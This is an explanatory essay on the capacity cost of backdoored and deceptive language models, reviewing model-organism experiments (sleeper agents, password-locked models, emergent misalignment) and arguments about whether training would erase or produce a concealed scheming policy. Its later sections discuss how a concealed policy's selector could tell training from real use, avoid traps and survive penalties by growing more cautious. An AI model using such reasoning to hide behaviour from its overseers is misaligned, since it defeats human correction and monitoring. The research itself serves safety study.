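In recent experiments, language models that learned a second behaviour for particular situations usually lost between 1% and 7% of their score on a standard test of general knowledge. The quality of their conversation and their accuracy in the subject of the second behaviour sometimes declined much more. Researchers train such models, which they call model organisms, to study a behaviour under controlled conditions. As in a multilingual model, the input selects the behaviour. The experiments measure the host's scores before and after training and the number of parameters that the training could change, so they do not measure capacity directly.

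### General knowledge and conversation

The best-known model organisms come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). They learned from demonstrations to behave deceptively when an artificial trigger appears. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) summarises the effect of this training on three tests of knowledge, reading and logic as mixed shifts of 1% to 6%. It lists no tests of ability for the model that Marks and colleagues trained with a hidden objective in 2025. Of the 11 earlier projects it reviews, only four reported a test of general knowledge, and none fully reported the quality of the model's conversation.

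Wang and colleagues measured both in 80 models from a project called Pando. Each is a version of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2.6 billion weights, and has a hidden rule for answering questions about whether to buy a car. The rules range from a single test, such as whether the car dates from 2010 or earlier, to decision trees up to four tests deep.

The original versions came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Wang and colleagues made a second version of each with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. Both methods used 100,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and an AI judge's rating out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

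| Depth of the rule | MMLU, supervised | MMLU, preference | Conversation, supervised | Conversation, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (original model) | 57.6 | 57.6 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 56.2 | 56.8 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 56.3 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 55.5 | 56.5 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 5.9 | 6.9 |

The original model had none of this extra training, so the losses at depth 1 could come from the rule or from the training itself. The supervised versions all had the same settings and number of examples, so those with the simplest rule are a reasonable control for those with the most complex. The most complex rule lowered scores by another 1.6 points on MMLU and 0.8 on conversation.

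Limited capacity is unlikely to explain the losses, since a tree four levels deep has at most 15 tests, or about 150 bits at ten bits per test. The training method had a large effect, as preference training installed the same rules with smaller losses. The supervised models had learned to answer with a single word, but this does not fully explain their poor conversation, because four models that also learned to explain their answers scored only 6.5 or 6.6. Adding ordinary web text to the training of three others left MMLU at 56.3% to 56.9% but lowered the conversation score to 4.6 or 4.7. The other text used when training a second behaviour can therefore do more harm than the behaviour itself.

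### Losses in the subject of the second behaviour

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to answer medical questions with a bias that depends on the patient. They used 1,500 examples with the trigger and 500 without it. Of these versions, 163 learned the bias well enough. The table shows average scores, as percentages of the original model's, for the 116 of them trained without general chat data.

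| Trigger and biased answer | Training | General knowledge | Conversation | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman: rheumatoid arthritis | Supervised | 96.4 | 99.0 | 79.1 |
| | Preference | 98.0 | 99.8 | 96.0 |
| | Preference, scaled down | 98.6 | 99.8 | 96.9 |
| Young patient: aggressive treatment | Supervised | 93.4 | 98.1 | 74.1 |
| | Preference | 96.6 | 98.7 | 87.5 |
| | Preference, scaled down | 97.8 | 99.6 | 92.1 |
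| Asian patient: low dose | Supervised | 96.7 | 99.1 | 89.1 |
| | Preference | 98.2 | 99.1 | 98.8 |
| | Preference, scaled down | 98.7 | 99.7 | 98.0 |

These averages are slightly too low, because Wang and colleagues counted any score above the original model's as 100%.

Some of the medical losses may come from learned mistakes rather than lost knowledge. In about half of the training examples with the trigger, the biased answer was clinically wrong, so the model learned mistakes as well as when to make them. Some of those mistakes may have spread to other medical questions. The losses are measured against the original model, which had no further training. A control trained on the same number of unbiased questions would help to separate the two effects.

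The weight change was also larger than necessary to produce the behaviour. In the rows marked "scaled down", Wang and colleagues multiplied the change by a factor between 0.5 and 0.9 after training. In one model with the age bias, biased answers were about as frequent as before when the change was reduced to 80%, but fell below the required rate at 60%. Scaling the change down over the full range raised this model's medical accuracy from 82% to 97% of the original model's.

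Again, the behaviour contains little information. If each of the 2,000 training questions had ten possible answers, their labels would contain about 6,600 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, 3,300 of the roughly 42 million trainable parameters could hold them. The losses are therefore more likely to reflect interference from training than a lack of capacity.

*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on general ability for a much larger model, Kimi K2.6. It found almost no change in general knowledge or text prediction after training the model to behave conditionally, although the control had far less training.

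### Passwords and the cost of selection

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models with seven billion weights to answer well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a weaker model, usually one with a billion weights. The tasks included programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

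The password was an ordinary sentence at the beginning and end of the prompt. In 80% of the examples that called for weak answers, the prompt contained a different sentence, so the model had to recognise the password rather than react to any added text.

Greenblatt and colleagues then gave each subject its own password, so the model had to check whether the password matched the subject and answer badly if it did not. Its answers became less accurate with the right password and were better than intended without it. The problem was greatest when the "subjects" were difficulty levels in mathematics, which are hard to tell apart. This looks like a failure of the selector, because the strong and weak answers were of the same kind as before.

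The experiment does not isolate how much having two modes reduces performance. The model that supplied the strong answers is a natural comparison, but it was trained differently. The weak mode may also need little extra capacity, since it covers the same problems as the strong one and only has to solve fewer of them.

### Damage that a knowledge test can miss

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a research note from June 2026, compares three groups of published model organisms with the models they started from. Most did well on MMLU, but they followed instructions less accurately, expressed less consistent preferences and predicted web text less well.

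Training material also appeared in unrelated answers. One set of models, each with 14 billion weights, had learned from invented documents about a fictional AI system. The name of that system or its fictional developer appeared in 15.2% of 18,584 answers. Of 300 such answers sampled, 41% had no connection to the prompt.

The evidence of general damage is disputed. One model used its reasoning format correctly in 56% of cases, down from 100%, but one of its developers replied that the training had used a format without reasoning. Another commenter argued that predicting web text is a poor test of a chat model, and that a model trained to be poetic or flattering will naturally follow some instructions less exactly. Many of these behaviours are meant to be active all the time, so their effects are weaker evidence of how much performance a model loses by keeping two modes separate. The original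 models used for comparison had no equivalent extra training.

### The size of the weight change

Most of these experiments used low-rank adapters, which add the product of two small matrices, *BA*, to a weight matrix *W*. For example, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes rank-32 adapters in SmolLM2-360M, which has 360 million weights.

If *W* has *m* rows and *n* columns, a change of rank *r* needs a matrix *B* with *m* rows and *r* columns, and a matrix *A* with *r* rows and *n* columns. Together, they contain *mr* + *rn* = *r*(*m* + *n*) numbers. As a share of the *mn* numbers in *W*, this is

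*r*(*m* + *n*)/(*mn*) = *r*(1/*m* + 1/*n*)

For a square matrix, the share is 2*r*/*n*, so it shrinks as models get wider. The table applies the formula to one square attention matrix from each of three models.

| Model and matrix size | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M, 960 × 960 | 0.21% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4,096 × 4,096 | 0.05% | 0.78% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 5,120 × 5,120 | 0.04% | 0.63% | 1.3% |

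A rank-1 change to the largest of these matrices takes 10,240 numbers, compared with 26.2 million in the matrix itself. Adding *BA* to *W* after training does not change the model's size.

A rank-1 change can affect a layer's output only when a trigger is present. *A* is then a single row *a* and *B* a single column *b*, so the change adds *b* × (*a* · *x*) to the layer's output for an input *x*. Suppose the second entry of *x* is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. With *a* = (0, 1) and *b* = (3, 0), the change adds (3, 0) to the output when the trigger is present and nothing when it is absent. In practice, the trigger's direction overlaps with other features, so the change also has some effect on the output for ordinary inputs.

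### Small changes with broad effects

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) used rank-1 adapters to change a model's behavior broadly. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples leads it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes related work by Soligo and colleagues, who extracted a single direction from the internal activity of a rank-1 version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They could add this direction to the original model to steer it, or remove it from the fine-tuned model.

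Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 answers containing insecure computer code, then asked it eight questions unrelated to code. When they trained only rank-32 adapters, which contain about 270 million numbers (equal to 0.8% of the model's weight count), 3.4% of its answers were coherent and misaligned. Full fine-tuning on the same data changed all the model's weights but produced such answers only 0.3% of the time.

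Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that changing the model's behavior in general is an easier way to lower the loss than learning only to write insecure code. Methods that can change few parameters therefore produce the general change, while full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn the insecure code without it. The result depends on the data, since full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice did produce broad misalignment, in about 19% of answers.

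Unlike most of the ability measurements, this experiment had an equally trained control, a model trained on 6,000 answers containing secure code. In a version of the test that used the model's normal chat format, 2.1% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 0.1% after training on secure code. The content of the examples therefore caused the change, not just the extra training. But the new behavior was not tied to a trigger, so the result shows how widely a small change can affect a model's behavior, not what a model loses when a second mode is added.

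*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning (2025)* reports a conditional behaviour from an even smaller change, a single vector added to the model's activity at the last token. The vector was the same for every prompt, yet the behaviour appeared only when the trigger did. A likely explanation is that the vector changes what the attention layers respond to, so that a trigger in the prompt leads them to pass on information that changes the answer. If so, the choice of behaviour depends mostly on the host model's existing weights. The behaviour worked on prompts like those used in training but generalised poorly, and so did one installed with an adapter.

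*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models (2026)* trained a separate adapter for each of ten tasks, and adding parameters did not reliably improve accuracy. In four comparisons, average accuracy at rank 1 was within two percentage points of that at rank 8. But even a small adapter can greatly reduce accuracy if it is left on. A rank-1 adapter trained to recognise abusive messages lowered average accuracy over 11 tasks by 7 to 34 points, while one trained on school mathematics changed it by between −5 and +1 points.

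### Limits of the measurements

Researchers have measured the overhead only for narrow second behaviours, such as a rule for buying cars or a bias in choosing treatments. These can reuse almost everything the host model has learned, and need far less new computation than a second general-purpose model would.

Most were also installed on purpose after pretraining, the long initial training on general text. The host had learned its skills by then, so the two behaviours did not compete for weights while those skills were forming. A policy that arose on its own during pretraining could have a different cost. Greenblatt and colleagues trained some models in two modes from the start, but these had only 18 million weights. The models applied simple functions to four numbers, and the weak mode skipped half of the 32 functions.

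Benchmarks can miss small losses. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a model that answers 60% correctly has a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points. If a packed model displaced 0.5% of the host's knowledge, as in the earlier example of 100 megabits in ten billion parameters, the score would fall by at most 0.3 points. On the 100 questions Wang and colleagues used to measure medical accuracy, the sampling error for one model is about five points. Giving both models the same questions reduces the error in the difference between their scores, and averaging over many trained versions reduces it further, but a loss of a fraction of a point would still be hard to distinguish from the effects of ordinary further training.

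## What the measurements imply for a concealed second policy

If a concealed second policy reused most of its host's knowledge, it would probably raise a large language model's training loss by far less than the loss varies between two ordinary training runs. This weakens one reason to expect training to erase such a policy, but it is poor evidence that training would produce one. In this section, capacity means the share of a network's weights that a second policy would take from its host.

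The argument that training would erase a concealed policy has three premises:

1. A second policy uses some of the network's capacity.
2. Taking capacity away from the host raises the training loss.
3. Training removes whatever raises the loss.

Each premise can fail. A policy that reuses the host's weights needs little capacity of its own. A network with spare capacity can give some weights to a second policy without raising its loss. And if the loss does rise slightly, the effect on training may be too weak to remove the second policy.

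### Simplicity and speed

Writers on AI safety have mostly discussed these premises in connection with scheming. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Such a system can work out from a single goal that it should for now do what training rewards, and do something else once it can get away with it, so it does not have to contain two separate programs.

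The idea that capacity is valuable first appears in this literature as a reason to expect schemers. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, part of the same work, Carlsmith explains that an algorithm that needs fewer parameters leaves more for other uses, which probably raises the model's reward. Almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so training could settle on whichever goal takes the fewest parameters. To produce a model that wants exactly what its developers intended, training has to settle on that one goal, which may be complicated.

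Carlsmith estimates that the saving in parameters is tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer still has to understand honesty to imitate it, and saves only the parameters needed to make it a goal. If the model had 2^50 concepts to choose from, 50 bits would be enough to point to any of them. At one bit per parameter, that is one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith adds that reasoning about when to cooperate or defect may need extra parameters, which could cancel the saving.

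Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) makes a stronger case that deception needs no extra weights. Hubinger compares several kinds of model that behave perfectly in training. They all need the same understanding of the world and ability to plan, so they differ mainly in their goals. A model that cares about what its developers want must store that goal, or a reliable way of finding it, in its weights. A deceptive model can store a simple goal, such as collecting gold coins, and use extra computation to work out what the developers want each time it runs.

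Hubinger also argues that becoming deceptive could lower the loss. Early in training, a model's goals only roughly match what training rewards. Suppose the model comes to understand the training process, and training then turns one of its rough goals into a long-term one. The model would then have a reason to use everything it knows about the training objective, so its performance would improve at once. In that case, the improvement would outweigh any loss from the capacity the deceptive policy used. This depends on the model understanding its training before its goals have become accurate, and Hubinger presents it as one plausible path among several.

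Both writers think a schemer's main disadvantage is the extra reasoning it has to do. Carlsmith imagines a network that can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If it needs ten steps to decide to play along with training, it uses 0.1% of its computation on that decision. Carlsmith doubts that saving 0.0001% of the parameters could outweigh this extra computation. Checking whether the time has come to act would take more reasoning, and secretly sabotaging work would take more still. But Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy and thinks both the extra computation and the parameter saving could easily be "in the noise" compared with factors such as how early the developers stop training.

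The extra steps matter only if the host would have used them. An ordinary network performs the same number of multiplications for each token whatever policy it follows, so using ten steps that would otherwise go unused adds no computation.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues that a well-tuned preference for fast algorithms could largely prevent deception. Hubinger doubts that such a preference would be practical for developers. He cites a translation experiment in which the smallest models able to fit the training data perfectly did worst on new data. The experiment varied network size, which changes both the number of weights and the amount of computation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of speed. Still, the result suggests that developers benefit from making networks larger than they need to be to fit the training data.

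Extra reasoning may matter even less in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) discusses a proposed experiment on a model that already begins its reasoning with a short passage of scheming. It predicts a 75% chance that the habit would survive as much reinforcement learning as the company DeepSeek used for its model R1-Zero, even with a mild penalty for length.

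### Whether an unused policy would fade

A concealed policy could disappear even if capacity were plentiful. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) points out that a schemer needs some computation that makes it stop cooperating when cooperation no longer serves its goal. If that computation never affects behaviour in training, nothing maintains it, and it may atrophy, leaving a model that just tries to do well in training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) makes the same point and adds that a model without the unused circuitry would be simpler.

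Weight decay, which many training programs use, could cause a concealed second policy to atrophy, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step removes one part in 100,000. A weight that affects no training example would fall to 37% of its original size after 100,000 steps and to 5% after 300,000. If the host also uses the weight, training would restore it, because shrinking it would raise the loss. Atrophy is therefore a greater threat to a policy with its own circuits than to one that relies on the host's.

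Redwood Research's argument has limits. Developers also test models and discard those that behave badly, which favours any model motivated to pass the tests, including a schemer. A schemer may also use much of its scheming reasoning during training, since it has to work out repeatedly that cooperation is still the best strategy. Carlsmith notes that the model could store that conclusion instead of working it out each time, and training might then remove the goal that led to it.

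Experiments on forgetting give no clear prediction, since some models forgot a great deal and others much less. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues installed behaviours that survived later safety training, but that training was short compared with pretraining.

### Which costs of packing carry over

A concealed policy should reduce the host's performance less than an unrelated packed model of the same ability would. Guo and colleagues' networks had to divide the weights between them, whereas two policies in one AI system can share its knowledge of language and the world and most of its skills. The storage needed for the unrelated model is therefore a rough upper limit on what a second policy needs.

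That limit does not cover damage done by training. Wang, Bau and Wallace's medical models lost much more accuracy than the few thousand bits in their biased behaviour could explain. The damage might be smaller if a policy formed gradually while the host was developing its skills, but it could also be larger, because the two would compete during that time.

The packing experiments are a poor guide to how well a concealed policy would perform. Researchers trained each packed model directly on its own task, which corrected its mistakes. A concealed policy gets no such training in the behaviour it conceals, because showing that behaviour in training would expose it. It can use skills that the host learned openly, such as programming or planning, but it would have to apply them to something it had never tried, such as disabling a monitoring system unnoticed.

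Any side information must also fit inside the network. This rules out Guo and colleagues' method, however efficiently it could store a second network, because someone has to reorder the weights. A low-rank change that responds to a trigger is closer to a concealed second policy, because the input switches it on.

A network with a concealed second policy probably needs more computation at run time than the networks in most packing experiments, which ran one model at a time. The concealed policy has to check for an opportunity while the host runs. In Bushnaq and Mendel's formula, the number of circuits that fit in a network falls with the square of the number running at once, so running two instead of one cuts it to a quarter. If the checking circuit is much smaller than the host, the reduction should be much smaller. A model that did the checking in its written reasoning instead would need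 little extra circuitry, but developers could read what it wrote.

### Recognising the right moment

The resources needed for the selector change most when the second policy is concealed. In the packing experiments, the user usually names the task, applies a key or supplies an obvious signal such as a password. A concealed policy's selector has to distinguish between training, tests and real use from ordinary inputs, which developers may have designed to mislead it. Carlsmith compares the policy's position to planning a crime in a country where the police watch everyone and constantly set traps.

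If the selector activated the concealed policy by mistake during training, the policy would be exposed to correction. If training contains 10 million episodes and the selector misclassifies one in 10,000 as a real opportunity, the model shows the concealed behaviour 1,000 times, and training can penalise it each time. Keeping the expected number of such mistakes to one or fewer requires an error rate of at most one in 10 million.

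Traps make the problem harder because they can outnumber real opportunities. Suppose a model in use meets ten real opportunities and 1,000 convincing traps. A selector that acts on 99% of the opportunities and 1% of the traps would act about ten times on each, so about half of its actions would be mistakes. For 99% of its actions to be correct, it could act on only about one trap in 10,000. A more cautious selector would make fewer mistakes but also miss more opportunities. Carlsmith notes that long delays give people more time to make AI systems safe.

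Even simpler selectors can struggle to tell similar situations apart, as Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models did with difficulty levels in mathematics. But a selector can take up few weights if the host already represents the difference between a test and real use, because the second policy can use that information. Judging carefully whether a situation is a trap would take more computation. That judgement might also reuse general reasoning skills, and it would then be limited by how accurate the reasoning is rather than by how many weights it occupies.

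Training against mistakes may also fail to remove the policy. Hubinger expects that penalising a deceptive model for falling into a trap would usually make it more cautious rather than less deceptive, because raising the certainty it needs before acting is a much smaller change than replacing its goal. In a simple network, this could mean changing a single bias. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives more weight to the opposite possibility, noting that schemers may be trained away or withdrawn from use if they misjudge their situation.

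### How much loss a second policy might add

A scaling law gives a rough idea of how much loss a host would suffer if it lost some of its weights. Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known one in 2022 and trained Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, as part of the same work. The part of the loss that comes from limited model size is

406.4/*N*^0.34

where *N* is the number of parameters. The result is in nats, the unit of loss when the formula uses natural logarithms. For 70 billion parameters, it is about 0.083. With half as many, it is 2^0.34, or 1.27, times as large, which is about 0.106. Giving up half the weights therefore adds about 0.022 nats and raises perplexity by 2.2%.

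For a small share *s* of the weights, the added loss is about 0.34 × 0.083 × *s*. The table shows the full calculation for four cases. The last is the earlier example of 100 megabits of facts, which take up 50 million of the 70 billion parameters.

| Share of weights given up | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.022 |
| 10% | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0003 |
| 0.07% | 0.00002 |

Carlsmith's upper estimate of the number of parameters that represent a concept such as honesty is far below all of these. Setting aside a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model would raise its loss by about a hundred-millionth of a nat.

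The original fit had errors, but correcting them barely changes these figures. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program stopped too early. The corrected fit gives a size term of 482.01/*N*^0.3478, and the added loss is again about 0.022 for half the weights and 0.0003 for 1%. The corrected fit uses data reconstructed from one of Hoffmann and colleagues' graphs, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

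By the corrected law, for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters), giving up 1% of the weights raises the loss about as much as training on 1% less text. With 15 trillion tokens, it raises the loss about as much as training on 2.5% less text, because the remaining loss from limited text is smaller. Developers can change the amount of training by this much for reasons unrelated to the final loss.

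The law is an imperfect model of packing. It compares complete networks of different sizes, and a smaller network also does less computation. A host that shares its weights keeps all its neurons and connections, so, like a hashed network, it may lose less than the law predicts. The law also describes the average loss on general text, not the reward in later training, where losing a skill could matter more.

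Scaling laws are also uncertain beyond the models used to fit them. For each of four published sets of training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found laws that matched the data as well as the standard fit did. These laws differed 14-fold to 146-fold in the computation they predicted a much larger model would need to reach a given loss. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that a Chinchilla-type law fitted to 81 runs missed the loss of seven larger runs by 0.149 nats on average. The best method it compared missed by 0.009 nats, still about 30 times the penalty for giving up 1% of the weights. Each penalty is the difference between the losses predicted for two model sizes, so an error that affects both equally cancels. The penalties may therefore be more reliable than the predicted losses, but they are still best read as orders of magnitude.

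### Comparison with ordinary variation

Training the same model twice gives slightly different losses, because the random starting weights and the order of the training data differ. In *Loopback Transformer* (2026), two runs of a standard transformer with 191 million parameters differed by 0.009 nats, and two with 374 million differed by 0.006. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates a standard deviation of 0.008 for a model with 300 million parameters trained on only 200 million tokens. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), repeated runs of a model with 124 million parameters differed by roughly 0.01 nats on average during training.

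The variation can be smaller in larger models. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three different samples of text, and the standard deviation of the loss ranged from 0.0002 to 0.003, depending on the training settings. Even this model is much smaller than Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, so the comparison is only approximate.

A second policy that took half the weights would raise the loss by two to four times the differences between the *Loopback Transformer* runs. Developers might notice this if they had good forecasts of the loss. A policy that took 1% would raise it by only a thirtieth to a twentieth of those differences, so comparing the final losses of two models would not reveal it. This penalty would be only slightly larger than even the smallest standard deviation measured in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Developers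 also have no copy of the model that is known to lack the second policy.

### Why a small penalty can still matter

A penalty too small for developers to detect can still affect training. Developers compare the final losses of separate runs, but training adjusts the weights of a single model step by step. If slightly weakening the second policy would lower the loss, training will tend to move the weights in that direction, however small the gain.

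These small movements can build up. Suppose each step moves a weight by one unit in the direction that weakens the policy and by 100 units in a random direction. After *T* steps, the consistent movement adds up to *T* units, while the random movements typically add up to 100 × √*T* units, because many of them cancel. The two are equal after 10,000 steps, and after a million the consistent movement is ten times as large.

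*Physics of RL* (2026) finds a similar effect in a mathematical model of reinforcement learning. A way of reasoning that is rare at first can dominate by the end if the training tasks are varied enough. The model concerns reasoning about how to get reward, not concealed policies, but it shows why a rare pattern with a consistent advantage can matter.

The accumulation depends on three conditions. First, a small change to the weights has to lower the loss. If the host could use the capacity only after a large reorganisation, and the steps towards it raised the loss, training might leave the second policy in place. Training can miss an improvement that exists. In Howe and Wingate's models, it failed to find a better way of sharing weights between vocabularies.

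Second, training has to keep pushing in the same direction. The weights change throughout training, and a weight that is more useful to the host now may be less useful later. If the second policy shares weights with the host, training on the host's loss may preserve those weights. Third, training has to continue for long enough with large enough steps. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, so the remaining training may do little to change a policy that forms late.

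If a schemer and an honest model give exactly the same answers in training, reinforcement learning rewards them equally. Any pressure against the schemer must come from lost capacity, extra computation, weight decay or occasional mistakes by the selector. A large language model might therefore lose a small concealed policy over a long training run or keep it indefinitely, and measurements of capacity alone cannot determine which.

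### Possibility and likelihood

Even if a network can hold a second policy with almost no loss of performance, training may never produce one. Spare capacity made the packed models in the experiments possible, but each one exists because researchers chose a task for it and trained the network on that task. Commercial models aren't trained on any comparable objective for learning a concealed policy, so such a policy would have to arise as a side effect of training for something else.

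A hypothetical example shows how much the capacity needed to store a concealed policy can matter. Suppose that 20 of 100 training runs would produce a concealed policy at some point, and that the loss of capacity would erase half of these, leaving ten. If storing the policy used negligible capacity, the number would rise to 20, but no higher. If no run would have produced such a policy, the number would stay at zero however little capacity storage required.

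The argument for expecting schemers that Carlsmith takes most seriously is that many different long-term goals would lead a model to perform well in training, so training has many ways to produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this argument "hazy" and treats it mainly as a reason not to dismiss the possibility. AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) rejects this kind of reasoning. One difficulty is that a large network has a vast number of settings that fit its training examples and fail on new ones, yet trained networks often generalise well. Similarly, the number of settings that could hold a concealed policy is a poor guide to how often training finds one.

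The probability also depends on how many conditions must be met. Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that deception requires four properties, including goal-directed behaviour. If each had an independent 30% chance of developing, all four would appear together 0.8% of the time. But the properties may not be independent. A more capable model could be more likely to plan, pursue distant goals and understand its own training, which would make the combination more likely than 0.8%.

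Existing models provide more direct evidence on this question than measurements of storage do. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* reports that DeepSeek's R1 showed no traces of scheming in its written reasoning in regular training environments, although it knew a great deal about AI training and had room to reason at length. The essay attributes this to R1 having learned mostly from human text, which rarely describes someone working hard on mathematics problems as part of a secret plan. Reinforcement learning then added comparatively little information, at most a few megabytes by the author's estimate, mostly about how to solve problems.

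A commenter disputed part of this account, citing an OpenAI model that reasoned at length about what its training would reward. The author replied that those examples came from environments designed to encourage rule-breaking. Reasoning about reward also isn't scheming, which requires a goal that extends beyond training.

After considering such evidence, the author lowered an estimate, from about 25% to about 15%, of the chance that the first AI systems able to speed up safety research tenfold will scheme. Hubinger's best guess in 2022 was that training would lead to deception by default, while Wheaton puts the chance below 1%. This disagreement would remain even if a second policy took less capacity to store, because it is mainly about which goals training gives a model and when the model comes to understand its own situation.
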